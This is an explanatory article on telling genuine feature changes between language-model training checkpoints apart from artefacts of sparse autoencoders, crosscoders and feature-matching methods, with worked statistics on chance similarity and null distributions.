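# How to tell real feature changes between training checkpoints from artefacts of the method

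## What is compared between checkpoints, and what can look like a change

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one of those steps. Most developers release only the finished model, but a few also publish checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia, a family of open language models built for studying training, has 154 checkpoints per model, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000. A researcher can load any two of them, run the same text through both, and compare the values each computes internally.

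The comparison starts from activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a model holds at one layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, each vector has 768 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The common explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, with a direction in the space for each concept and some overlap between directions. Researchers try to recover those directions by training a second, much simpler network, then compare them across checkpoints. Much of the trouble comes from this second network, because training it again gives somewhat different directions.

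### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use the standard form, slightly simplified here:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

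Here $x$ is the activation vector of one token. The encoder uses the weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ to compute a strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature $i$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction $d_i$, which has length 1, by its strength, sums the results, and adds a constant vector $c$. The loss is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that pushes most strengths to zero. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token, a rule called TopK. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and one direction together with its strengths on all tokens is a feature.

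The usual measure of fit is unexplained variance, the share of the variance in the activation vectors that the rebuilt vectors do not reproduce. A value of 0 means the rebuilt vectors match the originals exactly. At 1, the dictionary does no better than replacing every token's activation vector with one constant vector, and values above 1 are possible.

This loss does not include concepts or any other dictionary. Two dictionaries with almost the same loss can divide the same activation vectors differently, and feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in the other.

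A crosscoder avoids the numbering problem by learning one set of features for several sources at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to checkpoints. With $a^t(x)$ for the activation vector of token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the basic form is

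$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W^t a^t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=c^t+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^t$$

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t\lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert$$

Each feature has one strength per token, computed from all checkpoints together, and a separate decoder direction $d_i^t$ for each checkpoint, whose length can vary. Training penalises a feature at every checkpoint where this length is above zero, so it shrinks the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature does not help to rebuild the activation vectors. The length, or decoder norm, therefore shows at which checkpoints the feature is present. A feature counts as the same across checkpoints if it fires on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that treated a feature as the same only if its direction stayed the same.

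### Similarity measures and matching rules

For two features with decoder directions $d$ and $d'$, the decoder cosine is $d\cdot d'/(\lVert d\rVert\lVert d'\rVert)$. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Using it to compare checkpoints requires them to share a coordinate system. If the whole activation space rotated between them, every cosine would fall even though the features kept their positions relative to one another.

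The correlation of feature strengths is the Pearson correlation between $f_i$ at one checkpoint and $f_j$ at the other over the same tokens, so it needs no shared coordinates. Strengths of 0, 0, 3, 0, 1 on five tokens and 0, 0, 6, 0, 2 on the same tokens have a correlation of exactly 1, although the second feature is twice as strong. The measure is also noisy for sparse features. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about ten times in a million tokens, and its correlation depends almost entirely on those ten.

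In a crosscoder the natural measure is the relative decoder norm. For checkpoints A and B it is

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

which is near 0 for a feature that exists only in A, near 1 for one that exists only in B, and near 0.5 for a shared one. The cut-offs are a matter of choice. Lindsey and colleagues, comparing activation vectors before and after one component of a model, took 0.3 to 0.7 as the shared range and called the choice arbitrary.

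With separate dictionaries, a researcher also needs a rule for matching features between them. Best-partner matching pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching, which the Hungarian algorithm computes, uses each feature once and maximises the total similarity of the pairs.

Suppose the earlier dictionary has features P and Q and the later one has R and S, with these cosines:

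| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Best-partner matching pairs the later feature R with both earlier features, P and Q. The other later feature, S, is left over and looks new, although it lies close to P. One-to-one matching pairs P with S and Q with R, because their total cosine (0.80 + 0.85) is higher than that of the alternative pairing (0.90 + 0.10). No feature then looks new, but P seems to have turned by 37 degrees instead of the 26 given by best-partner matching. When the dictionaries are the same size, one-to-one matching must also pair every feature, so a feature with no true counterpart gets a leftover partner at a low cosine, and its disappearance looks like a large rotation.

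### Four claims and four sources of difference

Studies of training make four kinds of claim about a feature: that it appeared (the later checkpoint has it and the earlier one does not), that it vanished (the reverse), that it rotated (it fires on the same tokens but in another direction), or that its function changed (the rest of the network now does something different with it). No similarity measure can establish a change of function, because these measures describe the feature rather than its effects. Establishing one takes an intervention at both checkpoints, such as ablation (removing the feature and letting the model run on).

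An observed difference between checkpoints can come from the model, the refit, a wrong match between features, or the data sample. Refit noise is the change in a feature that comes from retraining the dictionary while the model stays the same. The data sample matters when the two checkpoints process different text, or too little of it. Text that the model writes itself is especially risky. If a later checkpoint writes more line breaks, a line-break feature fires more often even if the model represents line breaks exactly as before.

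Researchers have four main ways of following a feature through training, and each leaves a different mixture of these sources in the result.

### One dictionary frozen across checkpoints

The simplest way to keep refitting out of the comparison is to train one dictionary and apply it unchanged to every checkpoint. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did this with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model was rewarded for correct answers in the required format. They pooled activation vectors from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model, trained a TopK dictionary of 12,288 features on the pool with 32 active at a time, and froze it. Because the pool covers later checkpoints, the dictionary can include directions that arise only late in training, which a dictionary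 trained on the starting model alone could not.

Du and colleagues measured the overlap between the features active at the start and those active later, as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. It fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. The unexplained variance barely moved, from 0.521 to 0.539, so the dictionary fitted the last checkpoint about as well as the first. They describe the overlap as roughly 28% turnover, which is 1 minus the overlap. This makes the turnover look larger than it is, because two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.716 share about 83% of their members.

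The steady fit is good evidence that the dictionary did not break down, but weaker evidence that it captured what changed. The dictionary left about half of the variance unexplained throughout, and it would miss a feature that arose in that half. Drift sizes also need careful interpretation. Du and colleagues define drift as the change in a feature's mean strength from the first checkpoint to the last. The largest drift at layer 27 is 0.060 in their comparison of layers, but their comparison of training runs lists a drift of 0.47 for one feature at the same layer. The layer comparison used dictionaries trained for that purpose, which may scale strengths differently.

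Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, argues that because a frozen dictionary's weights do not change, any change in its outputs reflects a real change in the model. Chopra fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and ran its activation vectors through published SAEs trained on the original model. After fine-tuning on a logical inference dataset, the cosine similarity between old and new activation vectors at layer 22 was still 0.960, but the similarity between the two lists of feature strengths was only 0.557. Chopra concludes that the dictionary shows a large divergence that is not apparent from the raw vectors.

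The claim is right in the narrow sense that a frozen encoder is a fixed function, so if the same token gives different strengths, its activation vector must have changed. Freezing also removes refit noise and mismatches between feature indices. But a large change in a feature's strength doesn't always mean a large change in its input. Chopra's SAEs set any strength below a learned threshold to zero. With a threshold of 1, a feature whose input falls 4%, from 1.02 to 0.98, goes from clearly active to absent. In a TopK dictionary, a feature whose input hasn't changed at all can drop out of the top 32 because another feature has grown stronger.

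The two cosines are also not directly comparable, because Chopra takes the cosine without subtracting an average, whereas the encoder first subtracts a constant vector. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their common part, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. Even a cosine of 0.960 reflects a sizeable change. If two vectors of equal length have that cosine, their difference is 28% as long as either vector. A fair test would add random vectors of that length to the original activation vectors and measure how far the cosine of the strengths falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, the drop would reflect the sensitivity of the encoder more than anything particular to fine-tuning.

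Frozen dictionaries also can't follow a feature whose direction rotates between checkpoints. If the model's direction for a concept rotates 60 degrees away from the frozen one, the projection falls by half, and if the encoder has a threshold, the feature may seem to vanish. Another feature may fire in its place and seem to be new. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue from frozen dictionaries that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones. They found that SAEs trained on base models reconstruct the activations of base and chat versions about equally well, although individual features fire differently. Equally good reconstruction rules out a wholesale failure of the dictionary, but it is a weak test for new concepts, because a concept that occurs on few tokens adds almost nothing to the total error.

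Sometimes the whole dictionary fails. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, and then applied it to versions of CLIP fine-tuned in several ways on image classification.

| Training | Unexplained variance, before and after | Overlap of active features with the starting model |
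|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Du and colleagues) | 0.521, 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP (Morelli and colleagues) | 0.22, 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned weights averaged with the original ones | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on any movement of the activation vectors | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on newly active features | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.78 |

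The last three rows are also from Morelli and colleagues, who report overlap as the share of the original features that survive, so their figures are not quite comparable with Du and colleagues' figure. After ordinary fine-tuning, the frozen dictionary reconstructs the activation vectors worse than a constant vector would, so it cannot show which concepts remain or how CLIP changed. This undercuts Morelli and colleagues' claim, based on the overlap of 0.19, that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the semantic concepts. CLIP did change a great deal, and not only by a rotation of its activation space. They also report that centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that rotations do not affect, fell from 1.00 to 0.40.

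The result with the penalty on movement is harder to interpret. The dictionary fits as well as before and the kernel alignment is 1.00, yet a third of the active features differ. Morelli and colleagues conclude that the model adapts the features it uses, but small movements around the TopK cut-off would produce the same kind of turnover, and unexplained variance alone does not distinguish the two explanations.

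### A chain of warm-started dictionaries

A dictionary can instead be updated as the model trains. SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts each new dictionary from the weights of the previous one (a warm start) and trains it a little further on the next checkpoint. Each feature keeps its index along the whole chain, so features don't need to be matched between dictionaries. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first dictionary was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each.

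The justification is continuity. If the gradient is never larger than $G$, and a change in the weights moves an activation vector by at most $L$ times the size of that change, then one training step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the vector by at most $\eta L G$. But after step 1,000, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the same argument gives a bound 1,000 times as large between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues concede that the steps in real training are not ideally continuous.

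Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The cosine similarities were low early in training, rose steeply, and then levelled off. Directions kept changing even after the tokens on which a feature fired had settled into a stable meaning, which they call counter-intuitive.

A warm start can make a model look more or less stable than it was. With 5 or 15 million tokens per link, SAE training may stop before a decoder direction has moved far from its inherited position, making the model look too stable. Part of the late turning, however, might occur even if the model had not changed. A simple control is to run the chain through the same checkpoint repeatedly and measure how much the directions still turn. The concept represented at a given index can also change. Xu and colleagues count "shifting" features, which take on a new meaning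 during training, as one of three patterns, but the shift may be in the dictionary rather than the model. Their appendix warns that SAE training learns some of many possible features and can learn different ones when repeated, and they advise against reading the chain as strict tracking.

A test for artefacts of checkpoint order ran the chain backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and the overall curves kept their shape. This addresses the concern that early features fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. But every link still involves retraining the dictionary, so the test does not separate drift in the model from drift in the dictionary.

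Xu and colleagues also devised a measure that depends less on the chain. They take the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly at the final checkpoint (25 in their figures) and compute how similar those tokens' activation vectors are to one another at each earlier checkpoint. They then subtract the similarity of random tokens' vectors. For features tied to broad concepts, the measure rises gradually through training. Some of that rise comes from the selection, because tokens picked for being alike at the end tend to look less alike at any other time. The subtraction can also distort the measure. In one small GPT-2 model, the vectors of random tokens became almost identical in direction early in training, and the measure dropped to near zero for every feature at once.

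### Separately trained dictionaries, matched afterwards

Training a fresh dictionary at each checkpoint gives the best description of that checkpoint's activation vectors, because the dictionary doesn't start from an earlier one or have to fit several checkpoints at once. But this approach does nothing to reduce refit noise or matching error, and either can make a feature seem to appear, disappear or rotate when it hasn't.

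A check by Du and colleagues, run for another purpose, illustrates the problem. They trained SAEs of five designs on the same pool of activation vectors and looked for the closest match to each strongly amplified feature in the other SAEs. Among the sparse designs, the matches had a cosine of about 0.30, against about 0.05 for random directions. In a comparison of two checkpoints, a cosine of 0.30 would look like a rotation of more than 70 degrees, yet here the model was the same throughout. Because the designs differed, the mismatch is not purely noise from retraining the SAE, and two SAEs of the same design should agree better. Two denser designs matched each other at a cosine of 0.81, which would still look like a rotation of 36 degrees.

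Ge and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each Pythia checkpoint, but used these SAEs only to compare quality of fit with their crosscoder, which fit about as well at each checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues had already suggested that randomness in SAE training would make it difficult to group separately learned features.

### One crosscoder over all checkpoints

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. Two groups of features stood out. Some were present in the randomly initialised model, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and mostly lasted, with a decoder norm above 0.3 in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most features also changed direction sharply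 at around step 1,000, so their directions before and after it were nearly orthogonal. They rotated much more slowly after that.

The timing was similar with two other training runs of the small model, with a different text collection for the crosscoder, and with half as many checkpoints. These repeats support the result for features in general, but they are weaker evidence about any single feature.

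The comparison depends on the assumption that a feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint measures its presence there. Ge and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict from one checkpoint's activation vectors whether a given crosscoder feature is active. If the norm measures presence, the probe should do well where the norm is large. Across the features of a 6,144-feature crosscoder, probe error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867. The correlation is strong, but the labels came from the crosscoder, so the result confirms only that the norm tracks how well a probe can read the crosscoder's own feature at a checkpoint. It doesn't establish whether the network had one feature there, two, or only some correlate of it.

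The norm can also rise for reasons unrelated to the feature. Ge and colleagues scale the activation vectors of every checkpoint to the same average length. In a GPT-2 model, large signals for word position dominated the activation vectors at early checkpoints, so the scaling lowered the norms of the features present from the start. These features seemed to grow later, as the position signals came to make up less of the activation vectors.

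Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to join unrelated features in one slot, because whenever one fired, the slot would also add the other's direction and increase the error. They also argue that the joined feature would be hard to interpret, which their evaluation did not find. The argument is sound for features that fire on different tokens, but much weaker for features that fire on largely the same ones, where joining them adds little error and saves a slot. An early feature for the word "firm" and a later one for law firms could share a slot and look like a single feature whose direction rotated by 90 degrees.

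In the crosscoder equation, a feature's strength on each token is computed from all checkpoints at once, so a concept that forms at step 20,000 still has a strength on every token when the decoder rebuilds step 0. Even a random network gives different tokens different activation vectors. If the concept tends to occur on certain words, an early decoder direction can therefore pick up those words, and the penalty will suppress that direction only if it explains too little of the activations. Some of the near-orthogonal turning at step 1,000 may come from early directions that tracked words in this way. A rotation of the entire activation space would also produce the turning, and would fit with most features having turned together. The published projections do not distinguish between these two explanations.

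Ge and colleagues also argue that a crosscoder should not split one feature across several slots, because that wastes space in the dictionary, but their appendix contains a counterexample. Three features in the largest crosscoder all fire on long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training that begins and ends abruptly. Counted separately, they are two or three appearances and disappearances, but together they look like one concept that persisted, since exactly one such feature was active at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000. Larger dictionaries produced more of these splits. Ge and colleagues call them rare and suggest that slight changes in when the concept fires may justify separate slots. However, their search counted only features whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 with one another, so it would have missed a split in which the direction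 also changed substantially. A crosscoder can also make a feature look exclusive to one of two checkpoints when both have it.

### Null distributions and p-values

All of this argues for measuring false changes rather than reasoning about how large they ought to be. A null distribution is the set of values that a statistic takes when the change under test is absent by construction. To obtain one, a researcher repeats the whole procedure $B$ times in a setting where that change cannot have happened, and counts the number $k$ of repeats that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. The p-value is

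$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real result, because if there were no change, that result would be one more draw from the same distribution. Including it means $p$ can never be zero.

A feature from a dictionary trained on checkpoint A might have a best partner with a cosine of 0.74 in a dictionary trained on checkpoint B, so the feature appears to have turned by 42 degrees. The researcher trains 19 more dictionaries on checkpoint A, changing only the dictionary seed (the random number that fixes a dictionary's starting weights and data order), and finds the feature's best partner in each. If two of the 19 cosines are 0.74 or lower, then $p=(2+1)/(19+1)=0.15$, and refitting a dictionary to an unchanged model can produce a turn this large. If the cosine for checkpoint B were lower than all 19, $p$ would be 0.05, the smallest value possible with 19 repeats.

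The dictionaries in the repeats must have the same size, training budget, tokens and matching rule as the one for checkpoint B, or the difference in procedure will look like a difference in the model. This null accounts for refit noise and the matching errors that come with it, but not for an unrepresentative text sample, since every dictionary in it uses the same sample. A threshold of 0.05 applied separately to 12,288 features, as many as Du and colleagues had, would flag about 614 of them in a model that had not changed.

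## How similar two features look by chance

Best-partner matching gives every feature a partner, even if nothing in the second dictionary corresponds to it. With thousands of candidates, the best cosine is above zero even between unrelated dictionaries. This chance level is the baseline for claims that a feature vanished. If the feature's best partner at the later checkpoint is no closer than the best of the same number of random directions, the later dictionary shows no sign of the feature. Testing whether a feature with a good partner has changed direction requires a different baseline, which comes from refits of the unchanged model.

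### The best of m random directions

Take a feature with a fixed direction and $m$ candidates, drawn independently and uniformly from all directions in $d$ dimensions. The cosine $t$ between the feature and any one candidate has the density

$$p(t)\propto(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For large $d$ this is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) gives the corresponding limit laws for the angles within a large set of random vectors, including the smallest and largest angles.

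Let $F(t)$ be the probability that one cosine is at most $t$. The largest of the $m$ cosines is at most $t$ only if all of them are, which has probability $F(t)^m$. The value $t_q$ that the largest cosine stays below with probability $q$ therefore satisfies

$$F(t_q)^m=q,\qquad 1-F(t_q)=1-q^{1/m}\approx\frac{-\ln q}{m}$$

The 160-million-parameter Pythia has $d=768$, and a dictionary with 32 features per dimension has $m=24{,}576$. For the median, $q=0.5$ and the tail probability is $0.693/24{,}576$, or about 0.000028. A normal variable has that probability of exceeding its mean by more than 4.03 standard deviations. One standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{768}=0.036$, so the median best cosine is 0.145, and the mean is slightly higher at 0.146. The best match for a feature with no counterpart will thus typically have a cosine of about 0.15, and one time in twenty the cosine will exceed 0.165.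 Even the closest of all 604 million pairs between two such dictionaries would have a cosine of only about 0.21.

The median depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary:

| Dimensions | 2,048 candidates | 24,576 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 0.122 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 0.390 | 0.459 |
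| 20 | 0.681 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

An estimate of chance similarity must include as candidates all the features that the matching rule could have chosen. Du and colleagues compared their closest matches, which had a cosine of about 0.30, with about 0.05 for random directions. Qwen2.5-1.5B has activation vectors of 1,536 entries, and in that space the closest of 12,288 random directions to a given feature has a median cosine of 0.10. If each of their SAEs had 12,288 features, 0.10 is the fairer reference. The matches are still well above it, but by a factor of three rather than six.

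### Fewer dimensions than the vector has entries

The lower rows of the table matter because activation vectors do not fill their space evenly. They vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two dictionaries that learn to rebuild them will both concentrate on the directions with most variance, so their features will be closer to one another than uniform random directions are. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal axes (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), the cosine between two directions drawn with that covariance has a variance of roughly $1/d_{\text{eff}}$, where

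$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This effective dimension equals $d$ when all variances are the same, and 100 when 100 axes share the variance equally and the others have none. With 100 such axes, the chance level for 24,576 candidates rises from 0.145 to 0.39, even though the space still has 768 coordinates. A null made of uniform random directions is therefore too easy to beat. A best cosine of 0.35 would look like overwhelming evidence against that null, but it would be slightly below chance within the space the activations occupy.

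How far the chance level rises in practice depends on the model and layer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of SAE decoder directions at layer 7 of GPT-2, which also has 768 dimensions. Effective rank is a similar count to $d_{\text{eff}}$, usually based on entropy, and tends to be higher. It was about 0.80 of the full dimension for features that recur in nearly every refit, and 0.59 to 0.65 for features that almost never recur. The lower end is about 450 dimensions, where the chance level for their 16,384 features is 0.18, compared with 0.14 at the full 768. So 100 is an illustration, not an estimate for that layer. The result also suggests that the chance level is somewhat higher for features that recur poorly, a difference that a single null for the whole dictionary would miss.

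### Directions with the covariance of the activations

The simplest stricter null replaces the uniform directions with ones that follow the data. The researcher estimates the covariance matrix of the activation vectors at checkpoint B and draws as many vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance as B's dictionary has features. The researcher then scales each vector to length 1 and finds the best partner among them for each feature from checkpoint A. Repeating the draw and the matching gives a null distribution of best-partner similarity for each feature. This tests whether the real partner is close only because dictionary B, like the random draws, favours directions in which the activations vary a lot.

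Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both kinds of direction for another purpose. They fixed a dictionary's decoder at random directions and trained only the rest, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens. One SAE design explained 43% of the variance with uniform directions, 57% with covariance-matched ones, and 85% when they trained the directions too. The matched directions clearly imitate a trained dictionary better, although a large gap remains.

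This null can also be too strict. Suppose one axis carries half of the variance and the other 767 share the rest. The effective dimension is then only about 4, and most random draws cluster around that axis in one direction or the other. A trained dictionary may have few features there, so real features elsewhere would be held to a threshold set by unrelated cosines. Researchers can check for this by computing $d_{\text{eff}}$ for the trained decoder directions as well. If it is far higher than for the activations, they can remove the dominant axis from both sets of directions before comparing them.

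### Dictionaries trained on surrogate data

Random directions also leave out any similarity that SAE training itself produces, which a surrogate null includes. The researcher generates Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activation vectors at checkpoint B, trains a dictionary on them with the same size, training budget and settings as the real one, and matches it to the dictionary for checkpoint A. Because Gaussian data have no sparse features, any agreement must come from the mean, the covariance and the training procedure. The null hypothesis is that these three factors also fully explain the match between the real dictionaries.

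Matching depends on how close the null's directions come to the real ones, so a good fit to the surrogate data does not mean the null has failed. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a Gaussian-noise baseline with matched mean and covariance reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 in a small transformer with 64 dimensions. The fit may well be worse in larger dictionaries for real language data.

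The hypothesis being tested depends on where the noise enters. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) fed about 1.3 million images of pure Gaussian noise to a vision model and trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the resulting activations. The model's layers had processed those activations, so the SAE features can reflect the model's learned weights. A match with one of them would suggest that a feature doesn't depend on natural images, but not that it follows from the covariance.

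The dictionaries in these nulls must also be related at initialisation in the same way as the real pair. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay near their random starting points for much longer than one would expect from the loss. After 10% of training, one SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but the cosines between its current and initial directions still clustered near 0.8. If two dictionaries start from the same directions and each drifts independently to a cosine of 0.8 with them, they will still have a cosine of about $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ with each other. Independent random directions would therefore be the wrong null for such a pair, and the surrogate dictionary should start from the same weights as the real one.

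### Permuted partners

A further null keeps both trained dictionaries and breaks only the pairing. It cannot test the best cosine, because renumbering the features of dictionary B does not change which of them lies closest. It works for a measure that played no part in the matching:

1. Match the features of A and B by decoder cosine.
2. Sort B's features into groups that fire about equally often.
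3. Replace each partner with a random feature from the same group.
4. Compute the correlation of feature strengths for the real and the replaced pairs, on tokens that neither dictionary saw in training.
5. Repeat the replacement many times to obtain the null distribution.

The null hypothesis is that a matched pair behaves no more alike than any two trained features that are equally common. Frequency matters because common features coincide more often by accident. If two unrelated features each fire on 30% of tokens, both fire on 9% of tokens and at least one fires on 51%, so their overlap is 9/51, or about 18%. If each fires on 1% of tokens, the overlap is 0.5%. Features in real dictionaries vary widely in frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that recur in nearly every refit fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, while those that almost never recur fire on 0.18%. Unless matched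 pairs are compared with features of similar frequency, part of a strong result could reflect how often the matched features fire.

Even with the grouping, this null is fairly easy to beat. A feature for French text will look more similar to its match than to a random partner that fires on semicolons, even if the match fires on Romance languages in general. Drawing the replacement from the 20 next-closest features in B makes the test harder and more useful, because it then tests whether the chosen partner is a better match than its neighbours.

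### A dictionary trained on an untrained model

None of these nulls shows whether the model's training produced the feature. Text has its own structure, and even random weights preserve some of it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three untrained versions of each. One was the published checkpoint at step 0. For the other two, they replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output). As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise for each token, so that a given word had no consistent vector.

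A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored how well each description predicted where its feature fired. The scores for trained and untrained models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, this variety increased in later layers. In the untrained models, it tended to be lower and did not increase, so their features mostly responded to only one or a few tokens.

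For work on checkpoints, then, a readable description is no evidence that a feature formed in training. The null hypothesis is that the text and the architecture are enough to produce the feature. To test it, the researcher trains a dictionary on the untrained model with the same tokens and looks for the feature's closest match there. Step 0 is the natural choice for claims about what existed at the start, such as the features that Ge and colleagues traced back to the random model. For a late checkpoint, a model with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones may be the better null. Heap and colleagues found that models randomised this way resembled the trained models more than the step-0 models did, and suggest that the size of the weights explains the resemblance.

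If the randomisation includes the embeddings, the trained and untrained models share no coordinate system, so the researcher should match features by the correlation between their activation strengths instead of by decoder cosine. Each match is still the best of $m$ candidates, so the researcher should compare its correlation with a null distribution for the highest of $m$ correlations.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a randomly initialised GPT-2 differently, by training SAEs with different dictionary seeds and checking whether the same directions recurred. Over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, a large set of the trained model's features recurred in nearly every run, while for the random model that set collapsed. The random model's features could still score well on automatic interpretation. Their failure to recur is in some tension with Heap and colleagues' results, because one might expect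 simple token detectors to recur. One possible explanation is that a dictionary of 16,384 features can't give each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens its own direction. With random embeddings there may be no preferred way to group the tokens, so each seed would group them differently.

### Agreement between seeds, in units of chance

The uniform null is weak but still useful as a zero point. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) derives it from the order statistics of inner products between random unit vectors, and it matches simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then measures agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds by taking each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other dictionary and averaging over all features.

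In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached agreement 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level after enough training. With less training, dictionaries above a certain size had seemed unable to agree.

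The ratios suggest that agreement is better in Pythia, but that is misleading. A mean cosine of 0.73 at 2.44 times chance implies a chance level of 0.30, about what the formula gives for 2,000 features in 128 dimensions. The ratio could never exceed 3.3 there. In Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, the chance level is 0.10 to 0.13 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 30,000 features, so 4.3 to 4.7 times chance corresponds to a mean cosine of very roughly 0.44 to 0.61. That is less agreement than in the arithmetic model. With $s$ for the observed mean and $s_0$ for the chance level, a fairer scale is

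$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical dictionaries. It gives 0.61 for the arithmetic model and roughly 0.4 to 0.55 for Pythia. Both figures would fall under a stricter null. If the arithmetic model's activations filled only 30 of their 128 dimensions, chance would be about 0.58, and 0.73 would be only 1.25 times as high.

Because agreement rises slowly, a researcher who stops training each dictionary when its loss flattens could compare a checkpoint with itself and find that every feature had changed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that agreement grows with training tokens, along an S-shaped curve, for dictionaries with 64 or 128 active features per token. With 256, almost no features recurred at any training length up to a billion tokens, so training longer doesn't always solve the problem.

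High agreement can be an artefact too. SAE training often includes a step that resets dead features, those that have stopped firing. When Liu used it, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without it. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure. A common version of the reset points dead features at activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Two runs may well pick similar vectors, and their reset features would then agree before either run had trained them. Anyone who uses resets should measure agreement at several points after the last one.

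Dead features can also distort the comparison without any reset. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that a feature that never fires still has a decoder direction and enters any statistic computed from the decoder alone. In two dictionaries with the same initialisation, dead features that never moved would match perfectly. The researcher should remove dead features from both the real comparison and the null.

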